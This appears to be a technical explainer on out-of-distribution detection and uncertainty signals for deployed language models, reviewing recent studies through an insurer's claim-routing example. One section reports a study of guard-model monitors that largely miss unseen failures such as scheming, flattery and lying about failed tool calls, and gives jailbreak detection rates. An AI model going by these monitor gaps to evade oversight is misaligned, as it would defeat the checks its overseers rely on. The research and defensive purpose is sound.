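The same problem appeared in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, with the correct labels. Even with this information, which a real detector lacks, the "oracle" made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other categories.

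Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they had no way to select the features that mattered. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising pictures of textures or of plants and animals.

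Logit-based scores fail in two ways. First, some familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Second, a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Images of striped textures produced about the same confidence as familiar photographs, and every logit-based score Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance at detecting them.

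Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, MSP accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images on average (an FPR@95 of 66.5%). The other logit-based scores had average FPR@95 values above 60%.

They also tested BART, a fairly small language model, using a version already trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%. On QNLI, which uses questions and Wikipedia text, the paper's main text gives a figure above 92%, but its detailed results list 83% to 88%. The scores missed most of the unfamiliar examples from both datasets, whichever QNLI figure is correct.

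A deployer might not mind the SNLI result. SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so BART may have been confident because it was right. A good model should handle many changes in its inputs without becoming less confident, so its confidence is a poor way to detect those changes. Li and colleagues make a similar point about photographs from a different hospital, which users often want a model to handle rather than flag.

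### Attempts to repair these detectors

Larger models learn more features, which improves detection, but slowly. With the largest image model that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, even the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector's was lower.

Another approach is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Disagreement is one way to estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which model is correct given limited data. The rest of a model's uncertainty, called *aleatoric*, comes from ambiguity in the data. With unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that estimated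 its own epistemic uncertainty. It became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added familiar ones to its training data.

*Outlier exposure* trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar examples. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions, $u$ gives every label the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. In one experiment this improved detection on most unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy or blurred ones. That would be a bad trade for a deployer whose inputs change in harmless ways.

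Adding an explicit "other" category has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one didn't help consistently either.

### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

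It seems natural to drop the classifier, model the distribution of familiar inputs directly, and flag anything with a low probability density. Li and colleagues show why this can fail. Whether an input is more likely to come from elsewhere depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

and a density model estimates only the denominator.

They illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers scores $-2$ and $2$ as equally suspicious, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the familiar numbers far below zero scores higher numbers as more suspicious. It detects unfamiliar numbers better, with an AUROC of 0.92, even though it models the familiar ones worse.

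What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the level of detail. Suppose half of the familiar pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and half show 10 breeds of cat. A model that has learned the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look unfamiliar. If the user wants to detect other species, the detector should treat all dogs alike, but the pictures don't determine which level of detail the user needs.

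Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real image features. As they made a density model fit familiar ImageNet features less well, it got steadily better at detecting inputs from ImageNet-OOD.

This criticism applies less to the likelihood ratio for text, because the ratio compares two likelihoods. It works when the base model approximates the unfamiliar text reasonably well. General language models are also trained on a much wider range of subjects than the airplane, cat and truck classifier, so their features usually distinguish a film review from a newsgroup post without training for that task. This helps explain the near-perfect far-OOD results for text. The problem of irrelevant features remains, because a language model's features also separate English from Swahili, whether or not the difference matters to the deployer.

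### Detectors for text in 2026

Most feature-based detectors for text average the features of all the tokens, so a few unusual tokens may barely affect the result. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text. Familiar texts have tokens near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, while unfamiliar ones have tokens near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to about $(0,0)$, so the average can't separate them.

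Their method replaces the plain average with several learned ones. For a text whose token features form the columns of $Z$, each average is

$$\bar z = Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w),$$

where $w$ is a learned direction and $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that point that way. The detector then measures how far each average lies from the corresponding average over all the familiar texts. With $\beta = 0$ every token counts equally, and the method can reproduce ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

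Hofmann and colleagues trained the detector on 100,000 familiar texts and tested it on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts came from other news publishers, Reddit and casual conversations. The average FPR@95 fell from 27.8% for the best earlier method to 4.7%. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the most similar to BBC articles, it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. This shift can matter in practice, because Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

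The gain was much smaller for English-to-French translation, where the unfamiliar texts included legal documents, medical text, film subtitles and the Koran. The average FPR@95 fell from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the detector still accepted most unfamiliar texts. Hofmann and colleagues caution that success on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Shaheen and Mendelson follow how a model's internal features change from layer to layer. They use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a model's internal state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each input they keep the ten strongest features at each layer, after removing very common ones. From familiar examples they estimate how often feature $i$ at one layer accompanies feature $j$ at the next:

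$$P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + a}{aD + \sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of familiar examples with that pair at those two layers, the sum is the total for all pairs that start with $i$, and $D$ is the number of possible features. The small constant $a$ keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. An input looks unfamiliar if its pairs are improbable on average.

Neither the new method nor the likelihood ratio was consistently better on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When the detector learned one of four categories of news story and had to recognise the other three as unfamiliar, the smaller model's AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.98 with the new method and 0.73 to 0.82 with the ratio. On far-OOD tests, the ratio stayed above 0.99, while the new method ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On CLINC150, which has 150 narrow kinds of request, the new method fell to 0.74 with the smaller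 model and 0.84 with the larger, apparently because the features were too coarse to tell similar requests apart.

A detector trained on business news accepted stories about technology companies' earnings. Accepting them counted among its errors because the dataset labeled the stories as science and technology, but a reader would probably have called them business news.

### Detecting unfamiliar failures

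*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a deployer's real concern, because its unfamiliar examples are also bad behaviour. Feng and colleagues studied *guard models*, classifiers that read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that an outsider can't be sure any given failure is new to them, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as flattery, scheming and lying about failed software calls.

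They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but, on average, only 38.8% of the new kinds. They then added a detector's score to the guard's:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

with $\lambda$ as large as possible without lowering the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. Adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 45.7%. With another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times as large. An ensemble of five guard models was no help, at 37.1%, because the five gave nearly the same scores.

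The combined monitor caught 70.0% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 46.3%, but less than 3% of conversations involving insecure code or deception about software calls. Averaging perplexity over a long conversation dilutes the signal when only a few tokens are unusual, much as in the two-token example.

Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the figure to 98.4%. After they added just 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's reference set, it fell to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of the new failures. The detector had correctly identified the Swahili conversations as unfamiliar, but their unfamiliarity was not evidence of a problem.

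### What a deployer can run

Many of these methods need more access than an organisation that rents a model has.

| Method | Access needed | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities for every possible answer | Familiar examples to set a threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features, or a separate embedding model | Familiar examples, ideally more than there are features |
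| Likelihood or perplexity of the input | Open weights | Familiar examples to set a threshold |
| Likelihood ratio | Weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version | Enough familiar text for fine-tuning |
| AP-OOD | Features of every token | 100,000 familiar texts in the main experiments; unfamiliar examples optional |
| Sparse-autoencoder transitions | Open weights and ready-made autoencoders for that model | Familiar examples |
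| Guard model plus detector | The conversations, and a separate open model to fine-tune | Conversations labelled safe or unsafe |
| Embedding gate | The input text and a separate embedding model | Approved inputs |

A deployer can also run the methods that need open weights on its own small open model. The insurer could fine-tune one on old claims and use it to compute a likelihood ratio for each new claim before sending the claim to the rented model. The ratio would estimate how closely the new claim resembles old ones, but it would not show how the rented model processes the claim.

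### A gate built from approved inputs

An *embedding gate* is probably the most practical of these options for a deployer with black-box access. It compares each new input with inputs the deployer has already approved and holds back any new input that is too different.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built an elaborate version to block harmful prompts. They used three public embedding models and about 40,000 safe prompts, with no harmful examples and no access to the model they were protecting. For each new prompt, the detector measures, among other things, whether it falls within the usual distance between neighbouring safe prompts and how many safe prompts have it in their neighbourhood. A second step learns which combinations of these measurements are normal for safe prompts. Even with only 1,000 safe prompts, the AUROC was about 0.9 on the harmful datasets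 they tried.

On six datasets of toxic or hateful text, the better version of the gate had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. When Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the gate flagged 2% to 19% of safe ones. They call this figure FPR@95, but it reverses the usual roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Results were much weaker on two other safety datasets, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest. DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, reached about 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest.

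The high scores may also overstate how well the gate detects harm. The safe prompts in each test came from the same collections as the gate's reference set, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere, so a gate could score well by detecting that a text came from another collection. This is a particular concern in the multilingual tests, where a gate whose reference set contained only safe English prompts had AUROCs of about 0.98 on toxic text in 14 languages. Flagging every foreign-language prompt would produce a high score, and some detectors did almost exactly that with the harmless Swahili conversations.

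The insurer could build a simpler gate from 400 old claims:

1. Remove any claims that its staff would not want to treat as normal.
2. Convert 300 of the rest into embeddings as the reference set, and keep 100 to set the threshold.
3. For each of those 100, measure the average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the reference set.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts 95 of the 100.
5. Send any new claim beyond the threshold to a clerk, and the rest to the model.

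Nearest-neighbour distance suits a small reference set better than Mahalanobis distance does. Embeddings often contain about 1,000 numbers, and 300 claims are too few to estimate how that many numbers vary together without simplifying the calculation. However, in Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation tests, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.80, and it barely beat guessing at separating CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from BBC ones.

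The threshold is uncertain too. If it is set using 100 claims, the true share of ordinary claims that the gate accepts could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If the insurer receives 1,000 ordinary claims a week, the clerk might get anywhere from about 20 to 110 of them.

Like any detector that uses the insurer's own reference set, the gate flags claims that differ from that set, not claims that differ from the developer's tests. It would probably hold back the first Swahili claims even if the developer had tested Swahili thoroughly, and accept ordinary English claims even if nobody had tested the model on insurance. Using public benchmark questions as the reference set wouldn't solve this. Farmers' claims differ so much from exam questions that the gate would probably flag nearly all of them, without showing the insurer which ones the model gets wrong.

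Adding twenty Swahili examples to the gate's reference set may be enough to stop it from flagging Swahili claims, but doing so doesn't make the rented model any better at Swahili. The insurer should first check the model's decisions on a sample of Swahili claims to find out whether the warning was justified.

### Inferring what was in the training data

A deployer might try to find out what a model was trained on through *membership inference*, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The basic method relies on the fact that models tend to give text they have trained on a higher probability than similar text they haven't. Most customers of commercial models can't use this method because they can't see the probability the model gives to the input text.

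Even with that access, it is hard to know how high a probability to expect. Short or formulaic texts get high probabilities anyway, as the reversed score for film-review sentences shows. Comparing the probability with a second model's can correct for this, but only if the second model is similar and did not train on the text. Outsiders can rarely confirm either condition for a commercial model.

Testing such a method is difficult for the same reason. A fair test needs two sets of texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them. If one set is older than the other, a method can score well by detecting changes in topics and vocabulary instead of membership in the training data. Outsiders cannot run a fair test on a model whose developer keeps its training data private.

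A deployer with text-only access can give a model the start of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A long, exact continuation of an obscure passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. Failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Even a perfect test of whether a claim was in the training data would be of little use to the insurer. Its new claims are private and recent, so almost none can have been in the training data, yet the model may still sort them correctly. Membership inference is more relevant to the public tests that a developer reports. If a model can reproduce the test questions and their answers, its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

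## Experiments with the model's own signs of uncertainty

The insurer's gate compares new claims with old ones but doesn't measure how the rented model handles them. Uncertainty signals are based on the model's answers. If they indicate more uncertainty when the model is likely to be wrong, the insurer could send it every claim, including those in Swahili, and pass the uncertain answers to a clerk, without knowing what the model had been tested on. In experiments, these signals work fairly well on short factual questions, but several of them become much less reliable on harder tasks.

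### Four signals that need only text

*Stated confidence* is the simplest signal. The insurer asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its chosen queue is to be right, or to list several possible answers and divide 100% among them. This takes little extra computation, but the numbers are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Training may also raise the numbers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in it score confident replies higher.

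*Agreement across samples*, or self-consistency, relies on the randomness in a model's output. The insurer sends the model the same claim ten times and counts how many answers match. If eight of the ten choose "send an assessor", the agreement is 80%.

*Semantic entropy* extends this idea to answers in free text, where the same answer can take many forms. Suppose the insurer asks what caused a loss and samples ten answers. Six describe a flood in different words ("the river burst its banks", "flooding"), three blame disease and one blames theft. A second language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into the same group. The entropy is then

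$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers described a flood, the entropy would be 0. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, even if they all meant the same thing.

An *external calibrator* is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. It has to be trained on examples already labelled right or wrong, but it needs only one answer per claim from the rented model.

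All four signals estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, not how unfamiliar the input is. The model may send an unusual claim, such as one typed in capitals, to the correct queue ten times out of ten, but split its ten answers between two queues for an ordinary claim that omits the date of the loss. The signals fail when the model is consistently wrong. After a change in the claims rules, for example, it may give the outdated answer every time, so the entropy of its answers is zero.

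### A comparison of 24 methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 text-only methods on four models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of four public datasets. TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation) have open-ended answers, while TruthfulQA was multiple-choice. The table gives average AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

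| Method | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five samples | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Confidence divided among candidate answers, one reply | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Confidence divided among candidate answers, five samples | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| SteerConf: stated confidence under prompts that urge more or less caution | 0.83 | 0.77 |
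| T3: the model explains the case for each option before judging | not tested | 0.86 |
| COTA: consistency between chains of reasoning | 0.70 | 0.50 |

No method was best in every test. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA, but another method did on CoQA. With GPT-5-mini on CoQA, SteerConf's ECE was 0.44 even though the model was right 96% of the time, apparently because the prompts that urged caution lowered its confidence far too much. For the same model, plain stated confidence was the best-calibrated method across the open-ended datasets.

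Combining five samples improved stated confidence more consistently than most elaborate techniques, but it took about five times as much computation. Having the model divide its confidence among candidate answers also helped, and it needs only one reply. The insurer could do this easily because its model has only three queues to choose from. It would still have to try a few methods on its own labelled claims, because the ranking of methods changed with the model and the dataset.

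### Pinocchio, an external calibrator

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an external calibrator on 32,419 answers that seven models had given to questions from 20 benchmarks. The calibrator takes as input the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model.

The main test used 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 to questions that were not in the training data. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. Asking GPT-5-mini to judge each answer gave 0.532, barely better than guessing.

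Hayes and colleagues also tried to repair stated confidence by *recalibration*, which uses labelled answers to replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 60% of the time, 95% becomes 60%. This reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.009, lower than Pinocchio's 0.107. But the AUROC rose only to 0.644, because recalibration barely changes how the answers rank by confidence.

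Pinocchio also worked on recent models. Its AUROC was 0.852 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose answers were in its training data. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose answers were not in the training data, including 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra on 380 answers. Hayes and colleagues did not compare Pinocchio with stated confidence on these newer models, so the size of its advantage on them is uncertain.

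The calibrator's scores reflect more than question difficulty. On 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, it ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed its overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

The headline AUROC of 0.863 is still too optimistic for a new use. Removing the benchmark and model names lowered it to 0.813. Removing only the model name lowered it to 0.850, which suggests that most of the gain came from the benchmark name. That name helps because benchmarks vary so much in difficulty, with the models answering 17% of the questions correctly in one and 88% in another. The insurer's claims don't belong to any benchmark, so the insurer has no benchmark name to supply.

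Pooling 20 benchmarks also makes ranking easier, because a calibrator can gain by assigning low confidence to answers from a hard benchmark, which are usually wrong. Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.557 to 0.958. The insurer has only one task, so this range is a better guide to what it could expect.

When Hayes and colleagues excluded five benchmarks at a time from the calibrator's training, its average AUROC on the excluded ones was 0.875, almost the same as on the rest, though similar benchmarks often remained in the training data. When they excluded whole subject areas, the calibrator became worse at ranking answers and its ECE was 0.271. Recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers from the new area reduced the ECE to 0.050 but did not restore the lost ranking ability.

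Recalibration had a similar effect on four open models that were not in the training data. With 100 labelled answers, it cut their ECE from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08. The insurer could recalibrate with the same 100 randomly chosen claims that it labels to measure the model's accuracy. It would have to be especially careful with Swahili claims, because Pinocchio's training data is entirely in English.

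Even a good ranking may save less work than its AUROC suggests. The models in the main test were right on only about half of the questions. If reviewers checked the lowest-scoring answers first and corrected the errors, they would have to check 79% of them all to bring overall accuracy to 95%. The saving would be larger for a model that made fewer errors.

### Why repeated answers can mislead

Sampling methods did badly on hard questions. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 questions, of which the model got about a fifth right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 and simple agreement had 0.477, both slightly worse than guessing. Pinocchio reached 0.811 on the same model's answers. Drawing 40 samples instead of ten made no difference. Results were similar for larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.489.

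They suggest two causes. On some questions, the model followed the same wrong line of reasoning every time, so its answers agreed. Also, the model that grouped answers by meaning had been trained on short sentences. When given several paragraphs, it failed to group different versions of the same right answer and sometimes grouped different wrong answers together.

Agreement did much better in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026). Across nine fairly small reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, agreement over 100 samples had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.635 for stated confidence. The questions had short final answers, which are easy to compare. This fits Hayes and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, where answers are also short.

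The insurer's task has only three possible answers, so the insurer can compare the model's answers without a second model. The model may still give the same wrong answer every time, and the insurer can measure how often this happens by labelling a sample of the claims on which all ten answers agree.

### When the task gets harder

A deployer moving a model to a new use wants its confidence to fall as its errors increase. Michael and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions from six tests and state their confidence. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

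Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and when judging whether a given answer was false, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Michael and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the tests differ in more than difficulty.

The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess their age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which is compared with the actual chance from US life tables. For guesses within 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. For guesses within one year, the figures were 34.2% and 9.6%. Confidence was lower for the harder question, but it fell only a little more than half as much as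 the actual chance did.

Part of this pattern is statistical. Any noisy estimate of accuracy tends to change less than accuracy itself, so it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. But LifeEval questions state the allowed margin, which makes their difficulty obvious, while a farmer's message contains nothing similar to show that it is hard to classify.

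Wang and Zhang's results fit the same pattern. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 82% of CoQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16. On HotpotQA, it answered 26% correctly, with an ECE of 0.64. If the insurer measured calibration only on easy English claims, it could badly underestimate the gap between confidence and accuracy on harder ones. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), also reports that models have particular trouble predicting a task's difficulty when the task is hard or lies outside the familiar distribution.

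A deployer might also ask a model whether it can do a task before letting it try. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks with Llama, GPT and Claude models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better, but the Claude models showed a trend towards more accurate predictions.

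In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do half of them. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the model saw the result of each job it accepted before deciding on the next. Even after this experience, all the models estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. Some Claude models accepted fewer jobs as they went on and earned more, but mainly because they became more cautious rather than better at telling which jobs they could do.

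In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Deployers who use a model for long tasks therefore cannot assume that its later estimates are better than its earlier ones.

These experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may judge themselves better. Reasoning models did better than others on LifeEval, which is a reason to expect some improvement, but they did no better on the long software tasks.

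### Changes of language, subject and wording

Zollo and colleagues tested what happens when a deployer calibrates a signal on one kind of question and uses it on another. Their method needs no right answers. For the insurer it would work like this:

1. Send each of 400 old claims to the model twice and record whether the two answers match.
2. Use half of the claims to train a small model that predicts a match from the claim and the first answer.
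3. Use the other half to recalibrate its predictions against the recorded matches.
4. For each new claim, collect one answer and use the predicted chance of a match as the confidence.

A single match or mismatch reveals little about one claim, but patterns emerge across hundreds. The main version uses the rented model's internal states. A version that used a separate open model to represent the text did nearly as well when the calibration and test questions were of the same kind.

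For the shift tests, the researchers used mathematics problems in eight languages, calibrating on some languages and testing on others. They also tested shifts between two sets of mathematics problems and between three sets of general questions. The table gives the ECE after each kind of shift.

| Signal | New language | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
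| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on matches | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Predicted match, trained on two answers per question | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Agreement over 100 samples held up best, probably because it measures the model's behaviour on the new question instead of relying on old ones, but it is far too expensive for most deployers. The predicted match was the best of the signals that need only one answer, but its ECE on mathematics was about twice as high as without a shift.

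Recalibrating token probabilities can make them less well calibrated after a shift. Without a shift, recalibration had cut their ECE on mathematics to 0.045. On a different set of mathematics problems it was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for unadjusted token probabilities. The eight languages tested were English, four Romance languages, Arabic, Russian and Indonesian, so the results may be too favourable for a language with less training data, such as Swahili.

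A deployer may also change its own instructions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, using ten versions of the instructions for each English question. The methods did not include agreement or semantic entropy. Most confidence scores barely changed when the instructions changed and the answer kept its meaning, so rewording the insurer's prompt would probably have little effect on them. The experiment kept the questions fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when farmers describe the same loss in different ways.

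The scores also barely changed when the model gave a different answer to the same question. On a set of science questions, the extra difference in stated confidence between answers with different meanings was about 3 points on a 100-point scale. This is a problem because conflicting answers usually cannot both be right.

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show how standard measures can miss this. They gave each imaginary question a difficulty, which set the chance that each of its ten generated answers was right. A score based only on difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC on a varied benchmark may therefore mean mainly that a signal separates easy questions from hard ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) raises a related doubt, since neither sampling nor external classifiers settle whether a model's confidence reflects an assessment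 of its own abilities. If the insurer's claims are all about equally difficult, a signal that relies on difficulty will be of little use.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the insurer has 99 labelled claims and wants its sets to contain the right queue at least 90% of the time. It asks the model to divide 100% among the three queues for each claim, and then:

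1. For each labelled claim, it subtracts the probability of the right queue from 1. If the model gave the right queue 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.80.
3. For a new claim, it keeps every queue whose score would be at most 0.80, meaning every queue with a probability of at least 20%.

A new claim with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets a set of two queues, and a clerk can choose between them. A claim with probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% gets a set of one queue, which the insurer can act on automatically.

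In general, with $n$ labelled examples and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(x_{\text{new}})$ is the set for the new input. The proof is short. Assume that the old and new claims are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new claim's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right queue.

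The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor model results in larger sets, and if most sets contain all three queues, the guarantee still holds but is useless. Hayes and colleagues tested how well a conformal method designed for text-only access ranks answers. On hard questions, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 for three models.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over possible batches of labelled claims and over all kinds of new claim. With a particular batch of 99, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Coverage can be high for common kinds of claim and low for rare ones.

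This unevenness is one reason why the guarantee lapses under distribution shift. Suppose 5% of the labelled claims are in Swahili, and the sets contain the right queue for 60% of Swahili claims and 91.6% of English ones. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised. If the Swahili share then rises to 60%, coverage falls to

$$0.4 \times 91.6\% + 0.6 \times 60\% \approx 73\%.$$

The old and new claims are no longer exchangeable, because a Swahili claim is now much more likely to come from the new batch. The new scores tend to be higher than the old ones, so the old threshold is too strict. A change in the claims rules also breaks the guarantee, because the old claims were scored against answers that no longer apply.

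Nothing in the method warns the insurer of this. The sets may get larger if the model is less confident with Swahili, but an overconfident model can keep producing small sets that leave out the right queue. Under covariate shift, the insurer could restore the guarantee by reweighting its labelled claims, if it knew exactly how the mix had changed. Otherwise it needs new labelled claims. The guarantee for the recalibration in Zollo and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Even without a shift, it covers how often the model would repeat its answer, which may differ from how often the answer is right.

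### Average uncertainty as an alarm

One low confidence score is weak evidence that the insurer's traffic has changed, since ordinary claims sometimes get low scores too. An average over many claims varies much less. Suppose stated confidence averages 88%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 1,000 claims arrive each week. The difference between two weekly averages then has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a fall in the weekly average from 88% to 86% would be very unlikely by chance.

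The average is therefore better at detecting changes that affect many claims, and it can miss a change that affects only a few. If 5% of claims are in Swahili and their confidence drops by 20 points, the overall average falls by only one point, which is less than two standard errors. Among the 50 Swahili claims alone, the same drop is more than eight standard errors. The insurer should calculate separate averages for each language, region and type of loss, and allow for more false alarms as it adds groups.

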